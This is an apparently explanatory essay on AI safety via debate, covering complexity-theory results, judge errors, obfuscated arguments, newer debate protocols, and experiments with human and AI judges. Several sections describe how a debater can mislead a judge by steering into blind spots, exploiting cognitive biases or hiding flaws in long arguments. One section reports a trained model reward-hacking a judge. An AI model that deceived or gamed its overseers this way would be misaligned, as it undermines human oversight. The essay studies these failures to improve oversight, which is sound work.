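Theorem 1 allows a different judge H for each problem. For counting primes, H could add and test a single number, and for a switch game, it could check a list of rules. But debate doesn't work with every polynomial-time judge. For example, an algorithm that picks whoever used more words runs in polynomial time, but the debaters' best strategy is then to talk for as long as the rules allow, whether or not their answer is correct.

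Anyone who trains an AI system by debate faces the opposite situation. They have certain people available as judges and need to know which questions those people can settle. Instructions help, because a patient person can carry out almost any short procedure, but writing them requires a precise account of what makes an answer correct. Irving and colleagues give the example "Should we interview Eve?", to be judged from her résumé and links to her past work. Nobody knows how to turn that question into a switch game. The best available definition of the right answer may be whatever a sensible person would conclude after considering everything, which would make the judge's opinions part of the problem's definition. Irving and colleagues concede that their result may not hold up "if humans cannot formalize their criteria for judgment".

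### Human versions of P and NP

The debate paper compares P to what people can do and NP to what they can only judge. Replacing H with a person would turn these comparisons into definitions.

Alignment researchers have used such analogues to sort their own problems, with cryptography as a guide. Finding a flaw in a cipher is like NP, because one researcher can find it and the others can check it. Showing that a cipher has no flaw is like coNP, and in practice cryptographers trust a cipher after many people have tried and failed to break it. Designing a fast cipher that resists every attack is like Σ₂P, and governments have sponsored field-wide contests to do this. Showing that no cipher above a certain speed can be secure would require finding an attack on every design, and cryptographers leave such questions unsolved. In this scheme, designing a safe AI system resembles designing a fast,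 secure cipher, and proving that safe AI is impossible resembles proving that no such cipher exists.

The scheme describes what kind of evidence would settle a question, but it is a poor guide to how hard the question is. NP and Σ₂P both contain problems that nobody can solve, so success depends on the structure of the particular problem.

The definitions are also hard to make precise. Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with the size of the input, whereas a person has about the same working day and memory for every question. NP also requires that no witness for a false claim passes the check. If some argument would persuade the person of a false claim, then "there is an argument that this person accepts" holds for that claim too. The human version of NP is therefore useful only for questions on which nobody can fool the person.

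### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a company has made 2²⁰ (1,048,576) payments, and the question is how many are fraudulent. A judge who looks at a single payment classifies it correctly 99.9% of the time, so this judge gets about 1,000 of the payments wrong.

Alice and Bob use the halving protocol from the debate about primes. The true number of frauds is 5,000, but Alice claims 4,999. She wants to hide one fraudulent payment that she knows the judge will mistake for an ordinary one. At each halving she gives the true count for the half without that payment and a count that is one too low for the half with it. Bob is honest and always disputes the false count. After twenty halvings he has led the judge to that payment. The judge sees nothing wrong with it, so Alice wins.

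A judge who checked a payment at random would be wrong once in a thousand times, but in this debate the judge is wrong every time, even though Bob followed the falsehood as the protocol intends. Bob could have won only by disputing one of Alice's correct counts and steering the debate to another payment that the judge gets wrong, and this would also beat an honest Alice. If both debaters know all the judge's mistakes and play optimally, the winning total is the number of payments this judge would call fraudulent, whatever the true number is. Raising the judge's accuracy to 99.9999% would still leave about one misjudged payment, which could be enough for Alice to win.

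The 2018 experiment with digit images gives a small real example. When the judge saw six random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits. When a liar helped choose the pixels, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and the liar could especially easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player could not show a gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Debate made the judge more accurate overall, but the remaining errors clustered where the judge was weakest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect when AI agents do safety research, because optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

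### Allowing for errors in unknown places

The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to build a protocol on the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. This fraction depends on where the questions come from. People may be wrong on 0.1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most debates into that 0.1%. Developers can run the trained debaters to find out which questions debates end on, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly.

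The post's remedy is to let Bob overrule the judge on some questions. He picks a set that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total, and if the debate reaches a question in that set, he can replace the judge's answer with any other. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that works against every set of errors of that size.

In the payments example with ε = 0.1%, Bob could overrule the judge on about 1,000 payments, so Alice could no longer defend an exact total. But if the judge would call 5,000 payments fraudulent, Alice could still defend the claim that at least 3,900 payments are fraudulent, because that is true whichever payments the judge gets wrong.

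Bob's set may be far too large to write down. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Sampling questions at random would show whether Cliff overrules the judge too often. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the post leaves open how to avoid this.

A commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all questions, in which case Bob could overrule the judge on every one of them. Alice could then win only if she could prove her claim without the judge's help. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare people's answers with. One reply was to have teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the debates stop being useful and then lower it a little, but this only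 shows how much error the method can allow for, not how often people are wrong.

### Noise and unwritten rules

H is also deterministic. Random mistakes are easier to deal with than fixed blind spots, because repetition averages them out. If eleven judges each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000. Voting doesn't help if all eleven mistake the same fraud for an ordinary invoice.

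Noise also changes the debaters' incentives. With a deterministic judge, a debater who is certain to lose gains nothing by gambling, but with a noisy judge that debater may try a misleading statement that usually fails and sometimes works. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. They suggest that the judge could award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or a loss, so that debaters have no reason to take a gamble that lowers their average score.

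*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human slips in a different setting, where a person questions a single AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often the check in each round passes a false claim and how often the person carries out that check incorrectly. Even a small error rate matters in a long exchange, since a person with an independent 1% chance of a slip in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without one.

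Judges also have to follow the protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes provably correct protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the human should evaluate their arguments. Experiments have often not specified how judges should evaluate arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judges had to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Their verdicts therefore depended on their beliefs about the debaters' skill and behaviour, and no proof about H covers those beliefs.

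### What the judge has to understand

The theorem requires H to check a simple step, not to understand the whole argument. Irving and colleagues ask whether people can do this when the argument uses concepts they don't know. Suppose Alice claims that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and names the lemma where the first mistake occurs. The debate narrows to one inference. Alice and Bob both accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that it must be unique, so Bob wins. Alice can't then reject an earlier statement, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

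Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, since a statement might sound logical and still hide a flaw. A later test with a model as the judge gave some support to that worry. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) analyses twelve debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the wrong verdict. Eleven of the wrong verdicts came from the judge's own logical errors, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by contrast, mostly went wrong because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

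Long debates are another problem. In theory, a judge who can follow only three statements at a time can still judge a debate of 100, because each statement can repeat whatever the later ones need, and the judge only has to check that neighbouring statements fit together. But Irving and colleagues think people who judged this way might make more mistakes.

A debate follows one line of argument, but many judgements require weighing several pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces combine through a simple operation such as addition, but Irving and colleagues are unsure about other cases. The rules could also require debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only if the other side has overstated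 its strength.

This is especially hard when the pieces of evidence are related. Suppose a system passes ten safety tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion, but if they share a single blind spot, it is 10%. An opponent who examines any one test will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in how the results were combined. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that existing protocols such as debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

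### Prior beliefs and persuasive style

People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Debate may fail to correct this, because Bob's case can rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues proposed remedies including majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, and identifying questions that people cannot judge reliably.

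Carro, Mester and colleagues tested versions of these remedies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They recruited 507 people and chose science and technology topics that few of them would know well. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, in three turns each of at most 100 words. In the basic version, each participant answered the question before and after reading one debate.

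| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One system argues for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. Discussion among the judges after the debate produced no further gain. Confidence helped identify which verdicts to trust, since judges who reported at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 27.6% of the verdicts. Even with debate, a single judge was wrong in more than four cases out of ten. The debaters had no special training in winning debates, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had learned the judges' weaknesses.

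In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether exploiting human judges' biases changes their verdicts. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had one AI system accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, using extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case, without changing the facts of the story. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and the rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

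Only 30% of the participants correctly identified which side was biased. Those participants chose the biased side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6-point figure is not an estimate for ordinary debates. They also did not test whether debaters would learn such techniques in training.

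Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But that side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could partly reflect which stories were easier. Irving and colleagues had anticipated that speaking order could give one side an advantage. They suggested having the debaters speak simultaneously, as Carro and colleagues later did, or holding two debates, one in each order.

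Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. The model may simply have been following that instruction, although it was also told to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

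Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than small ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so their votes are not independent enough for mistakes to average out.

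### How much does the judge have to read?

Even a judge who never errs has limited time. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict under optimal play. With their protocol, the judge reads only O(log n) bits for every problem in PSPACE/poly.

They also prove the converse. If the judge makes O(log n) reads, meaning at most a constant times log n, the number of positions it could ever look at is polynomial in n. The debaters can skip every round the judge could never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list everything the judge might do, and a program given this table as a hint can find the winner with polynomial memory. So a judge with O(log n) reads can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly,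 and a judge who reads the whole debate can decide no more.

Finding an ordinary problem that provably requires much more reading would be difficult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a problem in NP needed at least log n + 6 reads, any circuit solving it would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

The result would reduce human effort, because a person would have to look at only one disputed step. But Alice can write out the calculation that contains this step only if everyone knows the judge's program. Nobody has such a program for a person, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose workings are hidden as an open problem. The method also leaves the judge with very little evidence, so a single misread bit can reverse the verdict.

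### Is there a threshold of judge performance?

Irving and colleagues argue that the PSPACE result indicates a threshold of judge performance above which, in practice, only the capacity of the AI models limits debate. They see the question as whether people are above that threshold.

The theorem supports this claim if performance means skill. H only has to do simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or checking one step of a computation, and a cleverer judge would not let polynomial-length debates settle a larger class of problems. Many people can do this, provided that someone can reduce the question to such steps.

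The theorem covers only judges who make no errors, so it does not support the claim if performance means accuracy. In the payments example, a single mistake can make an exact count unreliable, but the conclusion that there are at least 3,900 frauds still holds after 1,000 mistakes. The accuracy a judge needs therefore depends on the question and on how much error the argument can tolerate.

The experiments also give no sign of a single threshold. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate before the debates, at 84.9% and 85.3%. Afterwards GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. They also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found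 a benefit only where the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The structure of the debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge scored the model's answers without a debate, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic argued against the answers, the judge stayed accurate throughout training. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding another round of debate compensated for this.

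## What does the theorem assume about optimal play?

Winning a debate is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser played well, whereas a witness settles an NP question no matter who supplies it.

One mistake by Bob can lose him the debate about the primes below 16, in which Alice's total is false because of an error in her count for 8–15. If he mistakenly disputes her count for 0–7, every count she has to defend from then on can be true. After three more halvings, the judge tests a single number, finds that Alice is right about it and declares her the winner. The judge accepts a false total despite doing the additions and the final test correctly.

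Theorem 1 rules this out by assuming optimal play, which can take an enormous amount of computation. To choose the right half, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes of up to n bits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. That is about 10¹⁵ steps for 100 bits, which a large computer can manage, but about 10⁴⁵ for 300 bits, which no computer can. Nobody could play the 300-bit debate optimally, even though the judge could still referee it easily.

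### What the 2018 paper conceded

Irving and colleagues wrote that optimal play is "unachievable for any practical system", so near-optimal play is what matters. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest, and that although they might sometimes miss an argument, they would not try to mislead the judge. They called this hope "far from a solid argument".

Suppose Bob picks the correct half 90% of the time. He then follows a false claim through ten halvings in only 35% of debates, so a lying Alice wins the other 65%. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, but the reward may still favour honesty, depending on how often Alice wins when she tells the truth. If she wins 95% of those debates, she does better by being honest. If the truth is so hard to defend that she wins only half of them, training will teach her to lie. Irving and colleagues add that behaviour near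 the optimum depends heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values making a better argument relative to exposing a flaw.

Whether training can find near-optimal play is a separate question. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge to optimal play, and they described a cycle that would prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither of them lies, they get no practice at catching lies and forget how to do it. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes breaks such cycles, but it isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo used a pool, and later versions did without one.

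The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute. Self-play meets this requirement, since both debaters can be copies of one model. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. A debater may therefore know that its opponent is lying without being able to prove it, which became the main theoretical problem for debate two years later.

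Developers can detect some failures by asking judges for their opinion after every statement. If the last statements still swing the verdict back and forth, the debate has not settled the question. Other failures are harder to guard against. Debate is safer if the agents stay honest throughout training, and also if it can correct an agent that suddenly defects. Irving and colleagues point out that if safety depends only on honesty during training, a large enough disturbance may go uncorrected.

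### Simulations with random steps

The halving protocol can fail on random simulations even with perfect players, because Alice can choose the noise that suits her at every step without being caught.

Irving and colleagues considered two replies that Bob might make. He could name a quantity that develops implausibly over the whole run, such as the share of coin tosses that come up heads, but they did not believe that such a quantity exists in general. Or he could present a second run, just as plausible as Alice's, that leads to a different conclusion. That would be good evidence that a single run can't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a typical run.

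### Can any machine reach the optimum?

In 2020, readers of Hubinger's post on complexity classes disagreed about whether results at the optimum have any bearing on real systems. One commenter argued that nobody can, in practice, build a physical machine that solves problems outside P. Debate, amplification and similar proposals would solve such problems at their optimum, so nobody can build a machine that reaches it. The existing safety arguments for these proposals are about systems at the optimum, so the commenter concluded that they don't show that the systems people actually train would be safe.

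On this view, a proof that a proposal reaches a larger complexity class is bad news, because optimal play is then even further from what any existing system can do. For debate, the argument also assumes that P and PSPACE are different.

Another commenter replied that the complexity classes are an analogy, in which P stands for whatever a human can do. Under that reading, the first premise means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems humans can't solve, which is much less plausible. Taken literally, the premises also imply that no machine can outdo a person, because people could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing outside it. Real people's abilities don't match P. They can solve small instances of NP-complete logic puzzles, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

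The same commenter thought that a result about the optimum was still worth having. Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to reach the best policy given unlimited data and computing power, which real systems never have. The commenter would still trust an algorithm that engineers had adapted from one with such a proof more than an algorithm that never had one. Hubinger accepted that arguments about the optimum may not carry over to real models. He didn't count this against a proposal, but thought someone had to find guarantees that also hold away from the optimum.

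The analogy is a good answer to the first premise but doesn't address the last one, because Theorem 1 describes only perfect players, whatever P stands for. The physical argument is also too strong, because a machine can play perfectly when the question is small. For example, a laptop can search every final position of a game with 20 switches. The difficulty is with questions too large to search this way, which are the ones people would most want a debate to settle.

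The comparison with reinforcement learning is reassuring only if a nearly optimal system behaves only slightly worse than an optimal one. But in some debates, a very capable but imperfect Bob loses almost every time.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Christiano described this failure in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an idealised version in which Alice breaks a question into parts and answers each one. Exactly one answer is wrong, and neither she nor Bob can feasibly work out which.

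Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is false. Bob knows that her conclusion is wrong, so he knows that a flaw exists, but every step looks equally good to him. In a halving debate, he has to choose between two halves ten times. If he can only guess, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step, and otherwise Alice wins. Even if they repeated the debate a hundred times, Bob would have only about a 9% chance of catching her at least once.

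Alice can defend false answers by making her arguments long and opaque. Letting Bob win by declaring that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't solve this, because he could say the same about a sound argument of 1,024 steps, and the judge couldn't tell the sound argument from the flawed one. No long argument could succeed under that rule.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take an example from Barnes. The Miller–Rabin test is a fast way to check whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a number that isn't. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers below x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs the test and becomes confident that a factor exists. But to win, he has to pick an interval that contains one, then a smaller interval inside it that also does, and so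 on. Doing this reliably amounts to factoring x, and the security of RSA encryption rests on the assumption that this is infeasible.

Alice doesn't know the factors either, but she doesn't need them to play this way, and dividing up a range of numbers takes her almost no time. She has turned an easy question into many hard ones, which Bob would need an infeasible amount of computation to answer. Theorem 1 remains true because an optimal Bob would factor x, but no Bob that anyone could train would do so.

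Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation also arose without prompting in Barnes's earlier experiments, which suggests to them that debates may drift towards it in some settings.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a repair in 2023 that limits how much work an honest debater may need. In their definition, a debate protocol includes instructions for an honest Alice, who defends true "yes" answers, and an honest Bob, who defends true "no" answers. Both must run within a stated time and still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge has a much smaller time limit and may put only a limited number of questions to the oracle that stands for human judgement. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debaters and the judge.

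The protocol starts from a program M that everyone has agreed on. M might be ordinary code or a written plan, and some of its steps may be questions to a person. Let T be the number of steps M takes, S the amount of memory it uses, and l the length of a question to a person. Alice claims that M outputs "yes", and Bob claims it doesn't.

In the simplest version, Alice and Bob use the halving protocol from the debate about long simulations. Alice has to run M only once to know every midpoint she might need, and Bob can find any error she makes by running M himself. If T is polynomial in the length of the question, the work each of them does is also polynomial.

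In a second version, any party may cross-examine a debater by questioning separate copies of it that can't communicate with one another. With language models, this only requires deleting the earlier messages before asking the question. The judge may also look up parts of the debate without reading the rest. Alice now writes out the whole computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge reads only the few entries relevant to that step.

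The table gives the resource bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, omitting constant factors. The number K in the last row measures how sensitive M is to small changes in people's answers.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, people's answers fixed | T log T | S log T | A constant number |
| Cross-examination, people's answers fixed | T log T | l log T | A constant number |
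| Cross-examination, people's answers vary | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

For a computation of a million steps, log T is about 20. If each question to a person is 1,000 bits long, the judge in the second version does on the order of 20,000 operations, while each debater does about 20 million.

Obfuscation no longer works because Alice can't choose how to break up the problem. If the agreed program is a fast primality test, she has to write out the steps of that test, and Bob finds any false step by running the test himself. If the agreed program searches for factors one by one, T is exponential and the protocol has no efficiency guarantee.

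Alice may also be asked for something that M can't find by itself, such as a contract or a plan. She supplies a witness w, and M becomes the program that checks it. Almost the same bounds apply, not counting the time it takes to find w. Bob only has to check the witness Alice offers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these problems arguably the most important ones for safety, because they include the case where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will work.

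Limiting the honest debaters to polynomial time excludes a large part of PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, and the honest debaters would then need exponential time. With polynomial-time debaters, the theorems cover what people could in principle verify by checking every step of a polynomially long argument. In complexity terms, this takes debate back from PSPACE to NP, with human judgement as the oracle. Debate still reduces the judge's work, from as many as T steps of the check when judging the witness directly to one.

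Alice also has to produce the whole argument in a form that people could have checked. A very capable system may reach a correct answer by a fairly short computation that has no such written form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an intermediate model could cover those cases while keeping the honest debater's work feasible.

### When people's answers vary

In the last row of the table, different people may answer the same question differently, so each answer is probabilistic. The 2023 paper's treatment of random steps also belongs in this row.

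The debate goes through M one step at a time. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier results. She and Bob then each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The bit is 1 if the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability, and 0 otherwise. As long as one of them picks at random, the result is random, so a dishonest Alice can't control it.

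She can still misstate a probability. Bob may stop the debate at any step and challenge her. The judge then puts that step to people many times and compares the results with the probability she stated. If nobody stops the debate, the last bit decides the outcome.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction in the plan is to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob challenges her, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them agree that it is flawed, and Bob wins otherwise.

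But many tiny misstatements can add up. Suppose a machine works only if all 1,000 of its parts work, and each part works with probability 99.9%. The machine then works 37% of the time. If Alice says each part works with probability 99.99%, she can claim that the machine works 90% of the time. Her figure for each part is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the judge would have to ask about one part thousands of times to notice.

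The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every answer's probability by at most a small amount δ changes the probability of the final "yes" by less than K times δ. K is about 1 for a verdict that rests on a single human judgement, but at least several hundred for the 1,000 parts. Because the number of questions for the judge grows with K², the protocol saves work over checking everything only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

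Under this condition, Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the true answer is "yes" and at most 2/5 when it is "no". Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise the accuracy to about 98%. Irving and his colleagues checked a slightly different version of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

The number of questions is constant, in that it doesn't grow with T, but it is large. With the figures in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge draws about 20 million samples to detect an error of one part in 600. A tighter analysis might reduce the number of samples considerably, but asking a handful of people still wouldn't reveal an error that small.

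### Letting Bob be unsure

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write everything out. In software, for example, she would have to document every piece of her code fully enough to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. In June 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which again breaks questions into parts but changes what each debater has to do.

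Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. Before the first round, Alice answers the question and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes". Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
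2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A trusted random process marks each one true or false according to his figure, and he can take the earlier results into account when he gives the next.
4. A fixed rule works out from these marks whether the current claim holds. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
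5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the random marks. Alice also has to supply the relevant piece of evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to what came before.

Suppose Alice divides the 1,024-step argument into 32 blocks of 32 steps. Bob knows that one block contains a flaw but not which, so he gives each a 1/32 chance of being flawed. Alice doesn't know either, so she will most likely pick a sound block, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 1/32. If the same thing happens inside that block, he is off by at most 1/1,024. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscating. Bob has reported his uncertainty honestly, which the original rules gave him no way to do.

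The stakes rise each round. A dishonest Bob can keep his probabilities consistent with an early lie for a while, and an honest Alice may lose points during that time. Eventually Bob must either return to the truth, which exposes an inconsistency, or face the human judgement at the end. Alice's later reward is large enough to outweigh her earlier losses.

### Stability

The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to defend a correct argument. Bob can call every step slightly doubtful, and if the argument needs all of its steps, these small doubts add up to a large one. Each of his estimates may be so close to right that Alice gains little by challenging it.

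Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. A decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing every subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the conclusion's probability by less than ρ times ε. Their main theorem sets ρ to 1/2. If ε is 0.1, changing each subclaim's probability by less than 10 percentage points must change the conclusion's probability by less than 5 points.

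Ordinary deduction has trouble meeting this condition. If a conclusion needs two steps and Bob lowers each from certainty to just over 90%, the conclusion falls to about 81%, a much larger drop than the condition allows. If the conclusion depends on a majority of five independent pieces of evidence, the same doubts leave it above 99%. Mathematical proofs are mostly of the first kind, while a well-replicated scientific finding is closer to the second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity checks in reviews of research, where reviewers drop one study at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds.

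They also prove that an unstable argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports every human judgement it relies on. A majority vote over the pieces of evidence replaces each judgement, and the number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent, and a lack of independence can do more harm than instability. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may fail to win with a true answer, but a dishonest Alice gains no advantage, so the system becomes less useful but no less safe. If developers use majority votes to obtain stability and the pieces of evidence share an error, the vote may be wrong, and the debate can then reward a false answer.

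### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem of the 2025 paper concerns questions of length n for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that people could check in about nᶜ steps, for some constant c. It makes two promises about Alice's average payoff:

- If some available Alice can answer the question and every subclaim correctly, and the decomposition is stable, she can secure at least (1 − ε)/n on almost all questions, whatever Bob does.
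- For any Alice, however she argues, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most the fraction of questions she answers correctly, divided by n, plus a small error η. His computation is only moderately larger than hers.

With ε at 0.01 and n at 1,000, an honest Alice gets at least 0.00099 per debate. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions gets at most 0.0008 plus η. The difference is small but detectable in training. If Bob picked subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate, the difference would be about 1/nᶜ, or one in a million when c is 2.

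Another theorem describes the outcome training should reach, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply to it. If Alice's payoff is close to the best she can get under this arrangement, and the conditions on her knowledge and on stability almost always hold, she is right on more than a 1 − 4ε share of the questions, which is 96% when ε is 0.01. Developers can also use her average payoff as a warning sign, since it falls below a known threshold if she can't find arguments that meet the conditions.

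These are averages over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. To show that a suitable Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure that improves him step by step. Each step requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure, and ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

Bob's computation is moderate only by the standards of complexity theory. It grows in proportion to 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. The theorem requires only that this factor not depend on n. But with ε at 0.1 and c at 2, the formula for q gives about 12,800 before constant factors, so 2^(2q) has more than 7,000 digits. The error η must also be smaller than about 1/n to be useful, which makes Bob's work grow roughly as n³. He therefore saves effort over a complete check only when the full argument is longer than that.

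Prover-estimator debate covers even less of PSPACE than doubly-efficient debate with a witness. It covers only questions whose correct answer, yes or no, has a polynomial-length proof that people could check, which is the overlap of NP and coNP with human judgement as the oracle. Within that overlap, its guarantee for an honest Alice holds only where her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every part of it. In return, Alice never has to write out the whole argument, and she can't win by hiding a flaw that neither debater can find.

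## Can oversight proposals be ranked by complexity class?

Debate and amplification are not the only proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. If each proposal reaches a definite complexity class, the classes might show which one can help a supervisor most. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* listed several proposals this way on 16 July 2020. Six days later Hubinger revised the list, raising weak HCH and two related schemes from PSPACE to EXP:

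| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning, in which a model copies a human |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modeling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Strong HCH, market making with pointers |

Approval-based amplification works like ordinary amplification, except that the human scores the model's answers instead of giving it answers to copy.

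### Recursive reward modeling

In reward modeling, people rate an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the agent trains on those predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing this in stages. Suppose an agent has to write a fantasy novel. Rating each draft would mean reading a whole book, so people first train simpler agents to summarise the plot or check the prose, then rate the novel with those agents' help.

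Leike and colleagues compare a single stage to the formula ∃x φ(x). The agent proposes x, and the user decides whether x satisfies φ. If x has polynomial length and the user's check takes polynomial time, this corresponds to NP. Adding an assistant gives ∃x∀y φ(x, y), and k stages give k alternating quantifiers, which corresponds to the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy. The only class they name is NP, for the single stage.

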